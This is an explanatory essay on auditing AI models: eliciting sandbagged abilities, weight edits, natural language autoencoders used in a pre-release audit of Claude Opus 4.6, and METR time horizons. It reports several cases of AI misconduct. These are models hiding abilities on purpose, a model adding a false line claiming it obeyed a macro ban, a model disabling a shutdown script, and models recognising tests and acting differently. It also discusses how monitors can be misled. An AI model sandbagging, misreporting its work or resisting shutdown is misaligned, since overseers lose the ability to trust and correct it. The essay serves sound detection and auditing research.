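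The auditors ran out of time before they could do this for Oak's hacking challenges. They had trained Oak on other tasks, but its hacking score didn't change, so they wrongly lowered their estimate. A later test showed that one hacking demonstration would have raised Oak's score by 35 points. A demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points. Auditors who rely on training can therefore miss an ability if they don't know which task to train on.

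Changing a model's activations sometimes brings out a hidden ability as well as fine-tuning does. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, tested eleven models that hid an ability behind a password. They moved the activations along one direction to near a reference value from honest behaviour. This closed 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction, but an auditor may not have any examples known to be honest.

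### What success and failure show

Training on a demonstration works because it draws on abilities the model already has. One solved physics problem contains almost none of the chemistry and biology needed for the other questions on a science test. If training on that problem raises the model's score across the whole test, most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights, and the training mainly changed whether the model used it.

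Suppose an auditor sets a budget for prompting and training. An ability is within reach if at least one method within that budget gets the model to score at or above the threshold for having the ability, so a single success proves it. To prove that the ability is out of reach, the auditor would have to show that every such method falls short, but an auditor can try only a few of them.

If training on a demonstration fails to unlock an ability, the demonstration may have been poor or the training too short. For open-ended tasks such as research, there may be no correct demonstration to train on. Taylor and colleagues also warn that some models might resist this kind of training, and that models with a password may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag strategically.

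### Revealed or taught?

Improvement after training doesn't show that the model was sandbagging, because training can also help honest models. One demonstration raised Baobab's science score by 10 points. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but their opponent always replied the same way, so they could copy the demonstrated moves. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. Either the password didn't unlock everything, or the demonstration taught Oak something new, such as how to use the tools. Keeping the best of several trained versions also makes the gains look larger.

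This distinction matters for deciding what the original model could do, or whether it was concealing abilities. An auditor can ignore it if they only want to know what the model could do after a little training. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the tasks in dangerous-capability tests, which removes underperformance whatever its cause.

The same question came up in November 2026, when Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and Qwen's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

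As Barry (2026) explains in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Qwen's main problem was that it got stuck repeating itself. Before the edit, 93% of its answers reached the length limit, compared with 33% afterwards. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, with and without repetition, and used the difference in Qwen's average activations to find a direction *u* associated with loops. In two layers, it then changed 64 of the vectors *w* that the MLP adds to the activations:

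new *w* = *w* − 6(*u*·*w*)*u*

Here *u* has length 1. A vector that used to push the activations by *a* along *u* now pushes them by −5*a*, away from looping. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that this is equivalent to a form of activation steering and points out that Astra's instructions had mentioned loops as a possible problem.

The whole edit follows from two directions, a choice of 128 vectors and the number 6. The directions came from eight short texts, which could hardly have contained enough mathematics to explain the improvement. This is a better reason to doubt that the edit taught Qwen anything than the small percentage of weights it changed. That percentage still amounts to about 131,000 weights, which at two bytes each could store as much text as a short novel.

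Other experiments got large gains with even less room for new knowledge. *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that changing 16 numbers in Qwen raised its MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 24.2%. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that training 140 of Qwen's weights, using only correct answers that Qwen itself had produced, brought its score to 39.0%.

### Counting problems that the original model couldn't solve

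Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, tested more directly whether Astra's edit had added any ability. Qwen normally writes out its reasoning before answering. When they turned this "thinking" off without changing any weights, its MATH-500 score rose from 7.6% to 48.6%. The edited model scored 51.7% in their tests, so turning thinking off recovered 93% of the edit's gain.

They then gave the unedited model 32 attempts at each problem on which it had always looped, using eight changes to how it generates text, such as more randomness or no thinking. The problems it solved at least once made up its "reach". On MATH-500, 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers to the looping problems were to ones within that reach.

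The rest could be new abilities, or problems that the original model would have solved with more attempts. To find out, Yang and colleagues gave several models 32 attempts at the 101 problems outside the reach on each test. One model, a version of Qwen trained on correct solutions from a larger model, served as an example of taught ability.

| Model | MATH-500 problems solved | GSM8K problems solved |
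|---|---|---|
| Qwen with Astra's edit | 36 | 41 |
| Unedited Qwen, thinking off | 55 | 59 |
| Qwen taught by a larger model (three versions) | 44–52 | 72–73 |

The edited model solved fewer of these problems than the unedited one did with thinking off, even after allowing for unfinished answers. The edit therefore seems mostly to have brought out an ability the model already had. It made single answers a little more reliable, but a majority vote over four short answers without thinking reached 56.1% on MATH-500.

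The version of Qwen taught by a larger model clearly beat the unedited model on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, so the MATH-500 test could have been too insensitive to detect even real teaching. Auditors could use a similar comparison after training a suspected sandbagger, provided that repeated attempts at least sometimes bring out the hidden ability.

### What evidence of absence would require

An auditor can make a limited claim that a model lacks an ability by stating the time and data used to look for it. For example, a team with 80 hours and sixteen demonstrations might report that no method it tried raised the model above some score. This is useful evidence about what people with similar skills and resources could get from the model, but weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried.

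Two of the open problems Sharkey and colleagues list are about closing that gap. One is to predict a model's behaviour in novel situations, which would cover untested prompts. The other is to predict which capabilities will arise during training or fine-tuning. The second is probably harder, because the auditor has to describe what the network would do after its weights change as well as what it does now. For example, an auditor who examined Qwen before the edit would have had to recognise that it could solve many more problems if something stopped the loops.

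As with feature lists, finding nothing is stronger evidence when the method has a higher detection rate. Training on one demonstration unlocked both sandbagging models in the final game. Even if those two were a random sample of such models, the result would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. Eleven successes out of eleven, as in the experiment by Le and colleagues, would raise that minimum to 76%.

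Le and colleagues found that a direction fitted on school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge, so the subject didn't matter much. But the direction depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging. A method that works on every planted example could therefore fail on a model that learned to hide an ability in some other way.

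## Claude before release: reading activations alongside capability tests

In the sandbagging game, the team that had hidden the abilities could reveal the answers afterwards, but a company testing its own new model has no such answers to check against. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in early 2026, its researchers questioned the model, read its written reasoning, and used a new method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

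### From activations to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations *h* from one layer at one token, inserted into a prompt in place of a word's vector, and describes them in at most about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, estimates *h* from this description alone. Its score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the unexplained fraction used for feature lists. Always guessing the average activations scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

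A fresh copy of the model can't interpret activations inserted in place of a word, so training begins with a simpler task. The researchers cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point while predicting the next words. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's answer from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to compute the activations from the answer. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4.

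In the second stage, the two models train together without Claude's answers:

1. The verbaliser describes a set of activations.
2. The reconstructor estimates the activations from the description.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor's weights change to reduce the error directly.

Scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty helps keep the descriptions readable. In early runs that skipped the first stage, some verbalisers ended up producing garbled text even though the score improved.

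In one example, Opus 4.6 had to continue a couplet whose first line mentions a carrot and ends with "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the second line with "mouse" or "house".

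### Are the descriptions true?

Training rewards a description only for helping the reconstructor, so the two models could develop a private code. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information depends little on the exact wording or order.

They also tested whether the descriptions contained information the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Results on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only a little. On one, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

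However, many specific statements were false. For example, the NLA incorrectly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.

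The reconstruction score rose during training while the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat, so a better score doesn't mean that a larger share of the statements is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives a more extreme example from the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When an NLA's first stage used entirely implausible statements instead of Claude's guesses, the finished NLA reconstructed the activations nearly as well as usual, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

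This is possible because reconstruction only requires the verbaliser to be consistent. If the verbaliser always writes "a text about tax law" for a poem about animals, the reconstructor can learn the correspondence. Paraphrasing would not expose such a code, because a paraphrase of a false statement keeps the false meaning. Good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activations, but establishing that its sentences are true requires other evidence.

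Researchers can check statements about the input by reading it. Statements about what the model is "thinking" are harder to check, and the best evidence comes from interventions. In one experiment, the instructions to Opus 4.6 included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, as they had with the rhyme. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. Since the edit replaced only the word for reward, it can't have worked simply by promoting odd numbers. But the original behaviour was fragile, and it didn't seem to recur in the public version of the model.

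### What a description can leave out

A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and a small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output, as with the feature lists. Even a perfect score would cover only one layer at one token. It would not show how the model computed the activations or what later layers do with them.

An NLA can also miss something that researchers know is there. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to that remark did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information might be impossible to put into words. A model with a backdoor may be unable to describe the trigger, even if a method that examines its mechanisms can detect it.

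An automated audit showed that the choice of layer also matters. The audit tested a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly favor it. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

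Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text did not reliably help in either case. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for chocolate as a known bias of reward models.

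When agents could search only the first part of the training data, which contained the invented study, they did well without the NLA and gained nothing from it. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The researchers had changed the marking rules to credit evidence from internals. This was reasonable, since the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it helped the agents with an NLA.

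Most importantly for auditors, the researchers knew from earlier work which layer to examine, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model would not. The choice matters because NLA output for a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

### The audit of Opus 4.6

In the audit, the NLA was most useful for generating hypotheses that researchers could test in other ways. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to that language long before the model used it, often before anything in the conversation hinted at it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

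In another case, the user asked the model to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on its own answer. A separate method, which traces how features affect an answer, supported this. If the tool had worked correctly, it would also have returned 491, and the model's reply alone could not have shown whether the model had relied on the tool or on its own calculation.

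The audit also looked for signs that the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. One safety test places the model in a fictional company and checks whether it will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation was a test. But the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

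To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activations at each. They counted a response as test-aware if an automated grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the NLA flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), both about designing evaluations.

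The 5% cut-off is close to that 4%, so the count of ten is less informative than it seems. Rare mistakes also add up when 50 descriptions are checked per response. If the NLA and grader together wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the mistakes were independent, they would wrongly flag about 5% of responses.

Three experiments give better evidence that the measure tracks something real:

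- Responses in evaluations were flagged more often than those in ordinary use.
- Steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure in all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and steering away lowered it.
- Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

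The researchers conclude that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations or conditions, but that a result of 20% does not mean the model is 20% confident it is being tested.

### Why test awareness matters for scores

A model can behave better than it otherwise would when it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that interpretability researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They note that such a result is hard to interpret because the intervention may have side effects.

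The same problem could raise or lower capability scores. A model might underperform on purpose if it recognises a dangerous-capability test. If it recognises a familiar benchmark, it might recall published answers or write code just to pass the tests. For Opus 4.6, the NLA's descriptions sometimes included the benchmark's name, such as SWE-bench (a collection of programming tasks) or GPQA (a science test).

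The rewritten prompts help test whether recognizing a benchmark changed a model's score. The model naming the benchmark isn't enough to show this. One GPQA question about identifying a compound became a message from a chemist who had just made the compound, with the same data and four options. If a model does much better or worse on such rewrites, awareness of the test may be the reason, but the new wording could also have made the questions easier or harder.

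A model can also raise its score by misleading the grader. In training, Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, received a task that prohibited macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it had not. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations characterized this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned that purpose. If a capability test relied on that line, the model would get credit for a task it had not done as instructed.

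Later models may be harder to check by reading what they write. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are not specifically about awareness of tests, but they mean that a transcript that doesn't mention being tested is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model was unaware of the test.

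### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Researchers still rely on behaviour for a general measure of what models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives them tasks that people have also attempted and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Time horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

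The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly every task in the set used at the time. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires many tasks that it fails. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it.

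Measuring how long people take to complete longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Even so, the trend seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time.

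Some abilities, such as judgement, are difficult to score because the tests need expert judges, who may disagree about what a good answer is. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What activations add to a time horizon

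Nobody can read a figure like 12 hours from a model's activations, because completing a long task depends on thousands of steps, the tools available and whether the model recovers from its mistakes. NLAs also require too much computation for this. They generate about 500 tokens for every token they examine, which makes them impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. They are therefore hardest to use on the long tasks that are hardest to measure by behaviour.

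Activations can help researchers interpret a score they already have. They may show that the model recognised the test, tried to mislead the grader or reached the right answer without using the tool it was supposed to use. Each of these would change what researchers can infer from the score about the model's performance elsewhere. But finding none of them with an NLA doesn't establish that the score is sound, because an NLA can miss even a suspicion that the model has just written down.

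Outside evaluators may not be able to make these checks, because they normally see a proprietary model's outputs but not its activations. If they rely on the developer's reading of the activations, they have to trust both the method and the company.

### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's team had previously focused on breaking networks into understandable parts and working out how those parts interact.

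The DeepMind team was disappointed with the progress of full reverse-engineering, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction scores, but couldn't tell from a score how useful an autoencoder would be. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts suppressed test awareness best.

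The team now recommends choosing a task whose result would show real progress, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted, and trying the simplest methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to state that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

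Anthropic's reasons are more about urgency. Lindsey points to cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up prohibited actions. Investigators need to know why a model acted as it did, and they can't wait for a complete theory. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers will soon need ways to monitor activations.

Defenders of more fundamental work object that this approach favours research with predictable benefits. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce benefits within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI even if nobody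 fully understands intelligence.

The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important breakthroughs, though its members disagree about how much of it there should be. The team wants some researchers to continue this work, but thinks its appeal has already drawn in more of them than its value justifies. It also wants researchers to show that full reverse-engineering helps with practical tasks.

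*The pragmatic interpretability trap* rejects that standard. It argues that interpretability methods require extra resources, so judging them by the same results as simpler methods favors methods that score well over methods that improve understanding. It says NLAs fail because nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a description, and because the description may be invented. The first complaint is correct. The second is too strong as a judgment of NLAs' usefulness, since the NLA led researchers to the faulty training examples, which they could then check directly.

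The two sides also want answers to different questions. Partial methods can show why a model switched to Russian, because that takes only one correct explanation. Showing that a model has no dangerous ability requires an account that omits nothing relevant, so some researchers have good reason to keep pursuing complete understanding. But so far, the largest network that the Alignment Research Center considers more or less fully understood has 32 parameters, and the center only partly understands one with 432. Developers who are deciding now whether to release a model therefore have to use partial methods.
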